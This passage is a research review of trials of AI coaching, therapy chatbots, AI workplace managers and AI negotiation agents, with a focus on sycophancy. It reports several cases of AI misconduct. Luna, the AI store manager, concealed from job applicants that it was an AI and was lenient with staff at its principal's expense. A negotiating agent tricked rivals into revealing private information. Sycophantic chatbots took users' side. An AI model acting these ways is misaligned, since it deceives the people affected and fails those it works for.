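The most direct comparison of human and AI coaching is a trial by de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*. They randomly assigned 114 middle and senior managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, an AI chatbot or a waiting list. The human coaches had an average of 14.5 years' experience and offered four weekly one-hour sessions on Zoom. The chatbot ran on WhatsApp and followed a script for working towards goals, with a language model adding questions and summaries to suit the conversation. The researchers asked the chatbot group to use it for an hour a week.

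The table shows how each group compared with the waiting list after a month, in standard deviations. Self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to handle problems, and cognitive hardiness is a measure of resilience.

| Outcome, rated by the managers themselves | Human coach | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 (not significant) |
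| Stress | −0.52 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Self-efficacy | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Cognitive hardiness | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

The chatbot's one good result, on self-efficacy, is probably due to chance. Self-efficacy in the chatbot group had hardly changed since the start of the trial (0.05), and the difference from the waiting-list group disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

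The trial provides stronger evidence that human coaching helped these managers than that the chatbot failed to. De Haan and colleagues planned it to detect effects of about 0.7. With 37 people in the AI group, an estimated effect of 0.20 is compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit as large as the human coaches'. The published tests compare each kind of coaching with the waiting list, but don't compare the two kinds directly. Going by the group averages, managers with human coaches were ahead of the chatbot group by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on the first goal and 0.5 on the second. Only the second gap is larger than chance would easily produce.

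Many managers in the AI group also got little or no coaching. Nine said they had not taken it up and three more never used the chatbot, whereas only one person assigned to a human coach failed to take part. Part of a human coach's advantage may therefore be that clients are more likely to attend. Chatbot sessions averaged 18 minutes. Among the 25 managers who used the chatbot, the effect on the first goal rose to 0.42 but was still not significant. Even that increase may reflect who was counted, since people who persist with a chatbot may be those who would have made progress anyway.

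This chatbot also built very little rapport. On an alliance scale with a maximum of 84, managers gave their human coaches an average of 67 and the chatbot 40. People on the waiting list, who had no coach to rate, averaged 35 on the same questionnaire. The trial therefore cannot show how well an AI with a strong alliance would do. Alliance ratings predicted success on goals across all three groups, but people with human coaches scored higher on both, so the correlation would appear even if something other than alliance made human coaching work.

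De Haan and colleagues did not preregister the trial. The participants were distant colleagues of de Haan, who followed up until they had returned every questionnaire. This prevented the usual problem of missing answers, but because participants knew him, they may have reported the progress they thought he hoped for. Participants also knew that others were getting a human coach, and four people in the AI group asked to switch. Line managers' ratings of participants' goals correlated only weakly with the participants' own ratings (0.18 and 0.29).

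An earlier trial gave a more favourable result. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, gave business students in Britain access to a chatbot called Coach Vici for ten months. They scored goal attainment by multiplying each student's rating of how far she had achieved a goal by her rating of its difficulty. Scores rose from 26.1 to 41.1 among students with Vici and from 27.2 to 35.0 among those without it, a final gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. Only 148 of the 268 students answered every survey, though dropout was about equal in the two groups.

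The paper's better-known finding, that Vici did as well as human coaches, is less secure because students were not randomly assigned to one or the other, as they were to Vici or no coaching. The students with human coaches, who reached 41.2, were in a separate trial two years earlier. Their coaching stopped after six months, while the students with Vici could keep using it. The Vici trial also ran into the first months of the Covid pandemic.

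Vici followed a script and did not use generative AI. It asked whether a goal was important and feasible, had the student type out actions, and asked about them at the next check-in. Terblanche and colleagues think this rigour made up for its lack of intelligence, since a human coach may forget to ask. A script like this also cannot learn to please its users, and it asks a discouraged student the same questions as a cheerful one. The result supports regular, structured questioning but provides very little evidence about the coaches that companies now build on language models. However, the chatbot in the managers' trial also had a goal-setting script and achieved little. That trial lasted one month instead of ten, and its users were busier and knew that others were being offered a human coach. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result.

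### High ratings for an AI that was really a person

Clients can form a strong alliance with a coach they believe to be an AI. In Barger's experiment, 52 graduate students each had an hour of coaching on Zoom with one of five professional coaches. For half the students, software simulated an AI coach by replacing the human coach's face with an animated figure and making the voice slightly robotic. Those students generally believed they were talking to an AI, and the coaches seldom knew whether they appeared as a human or an AI.

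The students gave the supposed AI 72.7 out of 84 for working alliance and the human coach 74.5. The difference of 0.2 standard deviations was not statistically significant, but Barger calculated that detecting a medium-sized difference would take about twice as many students. The real advantage of appearing human could be zero or fairly large.

Since a skilled person did the coaching in both groups, the experiment tested how people react to the idea of an AI coach. Several students in the AI group said they felt safer than they had with an earlier human coach and less worried about making a good impression. If clients of real AI coaches feel the same way, they may be franker about what is going wrong, which would give the coach better grounds for disagreeing with them.

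People have rated real software less favourably. Passmore and colleagues asked 63 office workers to rate a single session with either a human coach or Alpina, a commercial AI coach built on GPT-4 Turbo. Alpina was instructed to be supportive and empathetic and to give no advice. For new insights, the median rating was 82.5 out of 100 for the human coaches and 42.5 for Alpina. For help towards a goal, the medians were 90 and about 28. The comparison was not randomised, and the human coaches recruited their own clients, who were probably inclined to favour them. Still, Alpina's low scores suggest that instructing a model to be supportive is not enough by itself to earn high ratings.

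A high alliance rating does not show that an AI has helped its users. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,205 anxious or depressed users of the mental health app Wysa, whose maker employed some of the researchers. Users rated the alliance at 3.64 out of 5 within five days of installing the app, when there had been little time for anything to improve. Conversely, Barger describes an eight-week study in which employees of a financial company formed no real alliance with Wysa, but most of them still reached their goal of becoming more resilient.

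Flattery could even raise the score. The questionnaire covers goals, tasks and the bond between client and coach, and a client can rate all three highly if the coach accepts a poor goal, sets easy tasks and is kind about both. In the single-conversation study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better supported by a sycophantic AI but did not rate its information any higher.

### Accountability and encouragement

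Conversation may help in coaching by making people feel that someone will ask about their progress. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested this in a preregistered trial with 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States. Everyone set three goals for the coming month. One group just typed them in, another first answered written questions about their career and priorities, and the third discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

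Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. Leon's lead over no help was 0.33 standard deviations. Its lead over the questionnaire was only 0.08 and not significant, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking about goals, which a questionnaire can also prompt. But the questionnaire group may have had an advantage. The app made them spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and 53 people gave up, so those who remained were probably more determined.

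People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable for their goals than those who had filled in the questionnaire (by 0.43 standard deviations) or had no help (0.68). Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is the clearest thing a conversation adds to written reflection. In their statistical model, accountability raised progress by 0.15 points relative to the questionnaire. But the total difference in progress between those two groups was only 0.11 points, and could easily have been chance. Leon did make a difference to progress compared with no help, but the part of that effect attributed to accountability was not significant. The progress ratings are also hard to interpret, because someone who feels answerable to an app may report more progress to it.

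If accountability matters, developers have a practical reason to avoid flattery, since people are unlikely to feel answerable to a coach who accepts every excuse. Leon pressed people to turn vague intentions into concrete targets. Its users' goals averaged 2.04 on a four-point scale for specificity, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire group and 0.75 for those given a plain form with no help. This mild pressure did not seem to put people off. Straight afterwards, they were more willing to recommend Leon than the other groups were to recommend the questionnaire or the plain form.

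A four-week trial of Bloom, an exercise coaching app, tested a gentler approach. Bloom's chatbot, Beebo, asks about people's goals, offers praise and empathy, and helps them plan their workouts. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), the app's safety filters treat negative feedback as harmful content, along with inappropriate comments about body image. Roughly half of the 54 participants used the full app, and the rest used a version without the chatbot.

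Both groups increased their physical activity by about the same amount, but Beebo's users became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that it was enough. Some said Beebo had helped them see that gardening or moving around the kitchen counts as exercise. The researchers regard this change of mindset as a success, because people who believe their efforts are worthwhile usually keep going. That is reasonable for someone who has been underrating a daily walk, but the same belief falsely reassures someone who barely moves. Comparing each person's belief with their recorded activity would help distinguish these cases, but the published account gives only group results.

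### Therapy chatbots

In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025), the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used the chatbot, Therabot, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. The developers had trained Therabot on therapist-patient dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).

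Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure how far users' own scores fell, so they include any recovery that would have happened without treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the people in the last group were at risk but had no established eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) had described them as diagnosed.

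People used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their alliance with it at 3.59, similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy. Wysa's users gave almost exactly the same rating after a few days, so the alliance cannot explain much of the improvement. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, and comparing Therabot with one does not show whether the therapy mattered or whether any attentive conversation would have helped as much.

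One trial suggests that designing a chatbot specifically for therapy may add little. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Relative to no intervention, depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither group changed significantly on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being. The trial had 44 to 60 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two chatbots. Only 39% of the app's users finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's.

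This matters because many people already use general chatbots for support, and *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* suggests that the chatbots' tendency to affirm users may be part of the appeal. During the trial, ChatGPT mostly ran on GPT-4o, the model that took users' side in the experiments on quarrels. The findings of the trial and the experiments are compatible, because someone who is told that a quarrel was all her sister's fault may well sleep better that week, and a depression questionnaire would record the better sleep but not the quarrel.

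Older chatbots also produced short-term improvements. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies, in which depression consistently fell but results for anxiety were mixed.

Hlynsson and colleagues tested AI in a smaller role, writing weekly feedback on patients' homework in a nine-week online course for social anxiety. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent. The researchers told some patients truthfully who had written their feedback and misled others, presenting AI messages as human or human messages as AI. Patients expected less from AI beforehand, but neither the real author nor the supposed one made a detectable difference to their symptoms or the therapeutic alliance. The gap between AI and human feedback was 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers stopped recruiting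 at 263 people instead of the planned 480, so they could not establish that AI feedback was as good as human feedback. Everyone in treatment also worked through the same course, which limits how much difference the feedback could have made.

These results apply mainly to people who were not in immediate danger. The social anxiety trial excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide or with severe depression, and the ChatGPT trial excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Therabot therefore produced its benefits under human supervision. The counts do not measure how well the chatbot answered the suicidal users. The Dartmouth researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician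 oversees it.

None of these trials specifically recruited people with delusions, for whom agreement may be the most harmful response. A woman who believes her neighbours are poisoning her can feel understood by a therapist who acknowledges her fear. An AI that agrees she is being poisoned also makes her feel understood, but it strengthens the belief that frightens her. She might rate the alliance the same in both cases.

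For older people, the controlled evidence is still limited to a few small, inconclusive trials on loneliness. Loneliness scores can't show how an agent should answer a woman with dementia who keeps asking when her husband will be home, because an agent that always promised he was on his way, whether or not it was true, might still improve her score.

### Flattery as a missing outcome

No coaching or therapy trial described here lists unwarranted agreement or praise among its outcomes. The closest substitute is staff review of messages. The psychologist in the social anxiety trial approved every AI message unchanged, which makes gross flattery unlikely there, but a reviewer looking for clinical errors could easily let through slightly excessive praise.

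Without such a measure, an improvement shows only the combined effect of everything the chatbot did. Therabot's users may have improved because it seldom flattered them, despite frequent flattery, or partly because flattery cheers people up for a few weeks, and each explanation would call for a different product. Most of the outcomes are also reported by the clients, and flattery would probably inflate their confidence, satisfaction and sense of progress.

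Researchers could fill much of this gap cheaply, because chatbots produce transcripts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* counted how often a chatbot raised points for and against a user's leaning, and a trial could count how often a coach does so for a client's plan. To measure how flattery affects results, the trial would also have to randomly assign people to versions of a coach that are equally warm but differ in how readily they agree.

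A trial under way at a large financial firm could offer an indirect test of sycophancy in AI coaching. In *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) plan to assign about 200 employees to either a certified human coach or a generative AI coach. The study is due to end in July 2027. They will measure employees' confidence in their own leadership and collect performance ratings from supervisors, whom the AI has had no chance to flatter. If the employees with an AI coach gain as much confidence as the others but their supervisors see less improvement, unearned praise would be one of the first explanations to check.

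## Experiments with AI as a manager

When an AI manages people, it acts on the employer's behalf in its dealings with workers. A worker is less at risk from flattery than a coaching client is, but more at risk of being influenced for the employer's benefit, for example by pressure to accept lower pay or an extra shift. Sycophancy can also harm the employer, because executives depend on their managers for bad news, and an AI that agrees too readily may tell them that a failing plan is working.

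### Lower pay without complaint

For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft. The 382 players they recruited as workers each spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating set the bonus for that round at nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Players also reported how motivated they were and how fair they thought the rating was.

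The researchers randomly assigned players to one of four kinds of manager. Some had a human manager, chosen from the players who finished the training first, and some had a human who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The rest had one of two AI managers, neither of which was a language model. The first applied human-defined principles based on how fast a player advanced towards the pickaxe. The second had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

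| Who gave the rating | Beginner / intermediate / advanced | Average bonus per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% / 32% / 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% / 52% / 31% | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 11% / 88% / 1% | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 47% / 52% / 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |
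| Players, rating themselves beforehand | 8% / 61% / 31% | 28 cents (implied) | – |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers felt about as fairly treated and stayed about as motivated. Under human managers, players who received a lower rating than they had given themselves thought it much less fair than players whose rating matched. Under the rule-based AI, that difference was less than half as large. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response, because people tend to see a machine's judgment as objective and are less inclined to take it as a sign of disrespect. This is an interpretation, since they did not measure emotional reactions separately, but one comparison supports it. When human managers delivered ratings that the same AI had influenced, players' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating matched their own.

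Dong and colleagues call this silent exploitation. They had switched off chat to make the human and AI managers comparable, so the AI managers could not praise or charm anyone, and they gave their top rating only 1% of the time. The manager in the warehouse example used praise to get a weekend's work out of someone, whereas these AI managers got the same work for less money without sending any messages. If workers take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, they are less likely to object, and objections help stop human managers from underpaying people. A test for sycophancy would not detect this, and neither would a test for manipulation, since the players knew that an AI was rating them and nobody pressed them to accept the result.

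The 40% applies only to the bonuses. Over three rounds, a player under the rule-based AI earned about 33 cents less than one under a human, which was roughly 4% of total pay once the fixed $7.80 for taking part is included. The comparison is between groups who could not see each other's earnings, so no player saw their own pay cut. Many had no reason to feel cheated, since 61% had rated themselves intermediate and the AI gave nearly everyone that rating. The AI was less likely than a human to rate players above their own estimate, but not detectably more likely to rate them below it.

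It is also unclear whether the AI underpaid people or the human managers overpaid them. The human managers gave the top rating more often than players gave it to themselves. High ratings cost the managers nothing, because they received a flat 50 cents a round and the researchers paid the bonuses. A supervisor with a limited budget might have given lower ratings.

The results for the second AI manager show that workers' tolerance has limits. Players saw the same robot figure and label as with the first, but nearly half of the second AI's ratings paid nothing, and both fairness and motivation fell. The harsher cuts may explain this, or the players may have noticed something odd in how it judged them. The rule-based AI's milder cuts may also have reduced motivation, since the margin of error for its effect includes a fall as large as the one under the second AI. Real employees also have months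 to compare payslips and complain to each other, while these players had 40 minutes and no way to talk.

### Better feedback from a distrusted source

Knowing that an AI was involved in their feedback made workers at a call centre in Asia perform worse. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a month-long experiment at a financial company whose staff telephoned people with overdue loans. The 265 employees were all new and on probation. Each day, they made 100 calls each and received an email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls, such as vague information or an insult to the customer, and suggested better wording.

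The company randomly assigned either an AI system or an experienced manager to write each employee's feedback. It separately randomized whether the email attributed the feedback to the AI or to a manager. About half the employees were therefore told the wrong source. This design separates the quality of the feedback from people's reaction to its stated source, which a simple comparison of AI and human managers would mix together.

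Employees performed 12.9% better with feedback written by the AI than with feedback written by a manager. Regardless of who wrote the feedback, employees who were told it came from the AI performed 5.4% worse than those who were told it came from a manager. If the two effects simply combine, employees performed about 7% better with AI feedback than with a manager's feedback when both were labelled correctly.

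The AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee per day, but the AI found more mistakes and recommended more corrections for each mistake, so its advantage did not come from gentler feedback. In surveys, employees who believed the feedback came from an AI trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs to software. Tong and colleagues think these reactions explain the loss and the higher quality of the AI's feedback explains the gain, though they call their evidence for both suggestive. The system predates large language models and could only correct calls against a bank of good practice, so it could not have learned to flatter from people's approval.

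Employees in this experiment were most productive when AI feedback was presented as coming from a manager. That gives companies a reason to deceive their staff, which would be manipulation by concealment even if every correction were accurate and useful. Tong and colleagues instead recommend that companies disclose their use of AI and explain its purpose. They also suggest using AI feedback for veteran staff, because the loss from disclosure was smaller among employees who had been there longer. But everyone in the experiment was a recent recruit, with three months' service on average, so the advice about veterans is an extrapolation.

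The label "AI" seems to have helped the employer in the Minecraft experiment and hurt it in the call centre. This may be because players only had to accept a rating and carry on with a game, whereas debt collectors, who could also lose their jobs to software, had to believe a correction enough to change how they spoke to customers.

### Whether workers think an AI boss cares

A human manager's praise means something partly because the worker thinks the manager might care. Li and Bitterly, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied whether workers think the same of an AI manager. They interviewed 20 food delivery workers in Shenzhen and surveyed 400 more in two Chinese cities. Half of the surveyed workers were managed only by an algorithm, which assigned orders, imposed fines and decided on dismissals. The other half used the same app but also had human managers,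 who checked in daily and helped them challenge penalties. Another 400 employees in the United States imagined working for a delivery platform under either an AI or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring in both cases.

Workers trusted the AI managers less. They doubted the AI's benevolence, meaning whether it had their interests at heart, more than its competence or integrity. The survey of riders is weak evidence that this is a matter of perception, because the human managers there did do more for the riders. The imagined jobs are a fairer comparison because only the identity of the manager differed, although people may react differently to a real boss. In additional studies with more than 1,500 US employees, the gap mattered most when people wanted emotional support, such as in a personal crisis. For routine matters like a request for time off, an AI could earn similar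 trust by being reliable.

These results fit Dong and colleagues' explanation of the Minecraft experiment. If workers do not think an AI means anything by its behaviour, they will feel less insulted by a low rating and less comforted by a kind email. This may protect them from an AI manager's flattery, but perhaps only weakly. In the experiments on quarrels, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it shifted their judgement about as much either way. The Hong Kong studies did not test whether distrust of an AI boss makes workers less likely to do what it asks.

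Li and Bitterly recommend leaving empathy to human managers and giving scheduling to AI. A small trial reported in the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* tested a similar combination of human and AI management at a Vancouver marketing agency that employs students working flexible hours from home. The AI manager set schedules with them, sent reminders and checked their timekeeping. Its maker, Inspira, ran the trial with academics from three American universities.

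| Manager | Success in getting workdays planned in advance | Success in getting staff to log in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 44% | 42% |
| Human alone | 45% | 44% |
| AI and human together | 72% | 46% |

Only 26 employees took part, or about nine per group if the groups were equal, so a few unusually organised students could have produced much of the lead in planning. Those with two managers may also have planned more because two managers were asking them to. The near-identical results for the AI alone and the human alone concern reminders, a part of management that needs little rapport. The agency's senior manager says that since the AI took over reminding staff, he gets on better with them and their conversations are more light-hearted. If he is right, the AI may have helped rapport by relieving him of that task.

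### An AI that hires and fires

The AI systems in the Minecraft and call-centre experiments each did one narrow part of a manager's job. Since April 2026 a language model has been doing most of the job at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs them on guaranteed pay.

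Luna concealed information from job applicants to benefit the business. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna interviewed applicants by telephone and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that disclosing this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Applicants would want to know who their boss would be, so this is influence by concealment. The call centre presents a similar temptation, because people there also respond better when they do not know about the AI. At Andon Labs, however, no manager appears to have chosen the policy, which Luna arrived at while trying to make a good hire.

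Luna was too lenient with its staff. Its own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded only six of these, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site summarising a report in The Decoder. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), drawing on a report in TIME, counts 27 late arrivals across the staff, and says Luna answered "no worries" each time. The Next Web also describes months of warnings and extra training, none of which had contractual consequences.

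Luna's leniency about lateness could be sycophancy towards staff at its principal's expense, much like a negotiating AI that gives away its client's money. Similarly, in Anthropic's earlier experiment with Andon Labs, staff persuaded an agent running a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. But Luna had also lost track of the handbook, so it may have been lenient because it had forgotten the rules. The published accounts do not distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether Luna was equally lenient while the handbook was still in its working memory.

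Andon Labs eventually stepped in. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company asked Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna at first recommended a formal warning, and agreed to dismissal only after a person prompted it further and said that the employee had already received warnings. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

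The dismissal is better evidence of how Luna responded to its superiors than of how it managed staff. The question about the right fit was leading, and Luna moved from a warning to a dismissal as the hints accumulated. But Luna had also learned something relevant, because under the handbook an employee who is still late after a warning can be dismissed. An honest human manager might have changed her mind for the same reason. Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. The stronger models may have judged the case better, or they may have grasped more quickly what the boss wanted.

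The staff seem unimpressed by their AI managers. One employee at the shop told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs also runs with an AI manager, Mona, the AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026). These workers' pay did not depend on Mona or Luna, however, so they could laugh at them with little risk. An employee whose hours and wages were controlled by an AI would have more reason to humour it.

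There is much more evidence on hiring than on supervision. Researchers from the University of Chicago and Erasmus University Rotterdam randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an AI voice interviewer, a human recruiter or a choice between them. The results are bad news for human recruiters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025). But success at interviewing may not carry over to supervision, where a manager may have to tell the same person month after month that her work is not good enough.

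### What executives hear

Employers can be exposed to sycophancy even without an AI manager, because human managers already consult chatbots. Gilman (2025), in *Your manager might be asking AI*, reports that bosses are turning to AI for major personnel decisions. Like a person describing a family quarrel, a manager who asks whether to dismiss someone gives the model only one side of the story. The employee has no chance to add missing facts, such as that the manager changed the deadline twice.

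In earlier studies, chatbots approved of users' conduct far more often than other people did, and assistants judged an argument more harshly if the user claimed to dislike it. A model might similarly rate an employee's work lower because the manager asking about it has called him difficult, or praise a reorganisation because the chief executive thought of it. It might also write too generous a performance review if the prompt suggests that the employee will read it.

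None of the workplace studies described here measures whether a language model inflates performance reviews or softens bad news for an executive. The low ratings in Minecraft are not evidence either way, because those AI managers had not learned from anyone's approval.

Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could give a model the same record of an employee's attendance and sales many times and ask for a review each time, changing only what the manager says about the employee and who will read the result. Any change in the rating would then have to come from the model's response to its audience. The same method would work for a failing project presented as either the chief executive's idea or a junior analyst's. Andon Labs could try it on the case it has already replayed by replacing the question about whether the employee was really the right fit with a remark about how much everyone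 likes him.

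## Negotiation tournaments and a market run by agents

An AI negotiator can fail by using friendliness to win concessions that the other side would have refused if it were thinking more clearly, or by being so agreeable that it gives away its principal's money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Most of the evidence, though, comes from experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other, and few studies have them bargain with people.

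### What a negotiator can win

In distributive bargaining, two sides divide a fixed sum. When a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a chair, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. Integrative bargaining involves several issues that the two sides prioritize differently. A landlord worried about an empty flat may care most about a long lease, while the tenant cares most about the rent. If the tenant signs for two years in return for a lower rent, both may do better than if they had split the difference on each issue.

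Value claimed is what a negotiator gets for its own side, and value created is the total for both sides. When only the price is at stake, researchers measure value claimed against the negotiator's fallback, such as the price of a similar chair at a second-hand shop. Subjective value is how the counterpart feels afterwards about the result, the fairness of the process and the relationship. A retailer that needs the same supplier next year has reason to care how that supplier feels.

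### The MIT tournament

In February 2025, researchers at MIT invited people around the world to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate with each other (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Each agent met every other agent in its round twice per exercise, once in each role, which made 180,098 negotiations across both rounds.

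GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the agent was supposed to press its own interests. A set could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the sets by hand, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

Warm agents reached deals more often in all four exercises. An early version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, also found that warm agents claimed less value in the deals they reached. That result largely holds in a July 2025 revision, which covers all 180,098 negotiations. The table shows what the revision's estimates imply for an agent with 50 more points of warmth and the same dominance.

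| Exercise | Average deal rate | Change in value claimed, all negotiations | Change in value claimed, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Job contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

The loss per deal was about 12% of the average for the table, but only 2% to 3% for the two contracts. Some of this loss may not come from concessions, because warm agents completed deals that colder agents would have lost. If those were difficult negotiations with little to gain, they would lower the warm agents' average even if warmth didn't reduce their gains in the others.

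The 2026 PNAS article also covers more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, describes a similar trade-off there, with aggressive agents sometimes getting strong terms but more often causing a breakdown. Coldness seems to have caused the breakdowns in the July 2025 figures, because dominance had no significant effect on deal rates in any exercise. Dominant agents also claimed more per deal for the chair and the job contract. A principal can therefore use a negotiator that is both pleasant and firm.

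Warmth helped almost entirely by keeping negotiations from breaking down. Among the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents created no more joint value than cold ones, so they were no better at finding trades across issues. Counterparts of warm agents gave higher subjective value ratings overall, but mostly because they were more likely to reach a deal. When there was a deal, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by at most about 0.02, compared with an average rating of 4.87.

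Those ratings came from the AI counterparts. To check them, the researchers had an AI read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guess how each person had rated the experience. Its guesses correlated fairly well with the real ratings (0.58), which supports using AI ratings as a rough substitute for human ones. The correlation does not show that warmth would affect people the same way.

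The effects are also weaker than the press coverage suggests. Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in what an agent earned in a single negotiation. The advantage adds up over hundreds of negotiations, and in the rental exercise 50 more points of warmth corresponded to an increase of about one standard deviation in agents' average scores. But warmth was not randomly assigned, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways.

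The overall winner, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Before each negotiation, it worked through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Another agent claimed a lot of value by tricking rival models into revealing private information, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for how counterparts felt afterwards.

Many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Warmth helped in the preliminary round, but participants who entered again made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. If companies react to competition in the same way, they may remove friendliness that was earning them money.

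### Earning less per deal and more overall

If an agent reaches a deal in a share $p$ of its negotiations, earns $v$ on average when it does and gets a fallback worth $f$ when it does not, its average result is

$$p\,v + (1 - p)\,f$$

In the tournament's contract exercises, a negotiator who reached no deal received 500 points. Suppose a cold agent earns 2,800 points per deal but reaches a deal 60% of the time, while a warm one earns 2,700 and reaches a deal 72% of the time. These invented numbers are close to those in the rental exercise.

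| Agent | Deals reached | Points per deal | Average if the fallback is 500 | Average if the fallback is 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 60% | 2,800 | 1,880 | 2,680 |
| Warm | 72% | 2,700 | 2,084 | 2,644 |

With the low fallback, the warm agent gives up 100 points per deal and still finishes 204 points ahead. It would match the cold agent even if it reached a deal only 63% of the time. The two agents score the same with a fallback of 2,200 points. At 2,500, the cold agent comes out slightly ahead because walking away loses few points.

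The value of warmth therefore depends on the principal's alternatives. A job applicant with no other offer loses a great deal if talks collapse, but a retailer with a dozen similar suppliers loses little if talks with some of them fail. The other side's alternatives matter too. Jared Curhan, who worked on the tournament, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly it is treated. The tournament consisted only of single encounters, so its results also exclude any later harm from a reputation for coldness.

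### Project Deal

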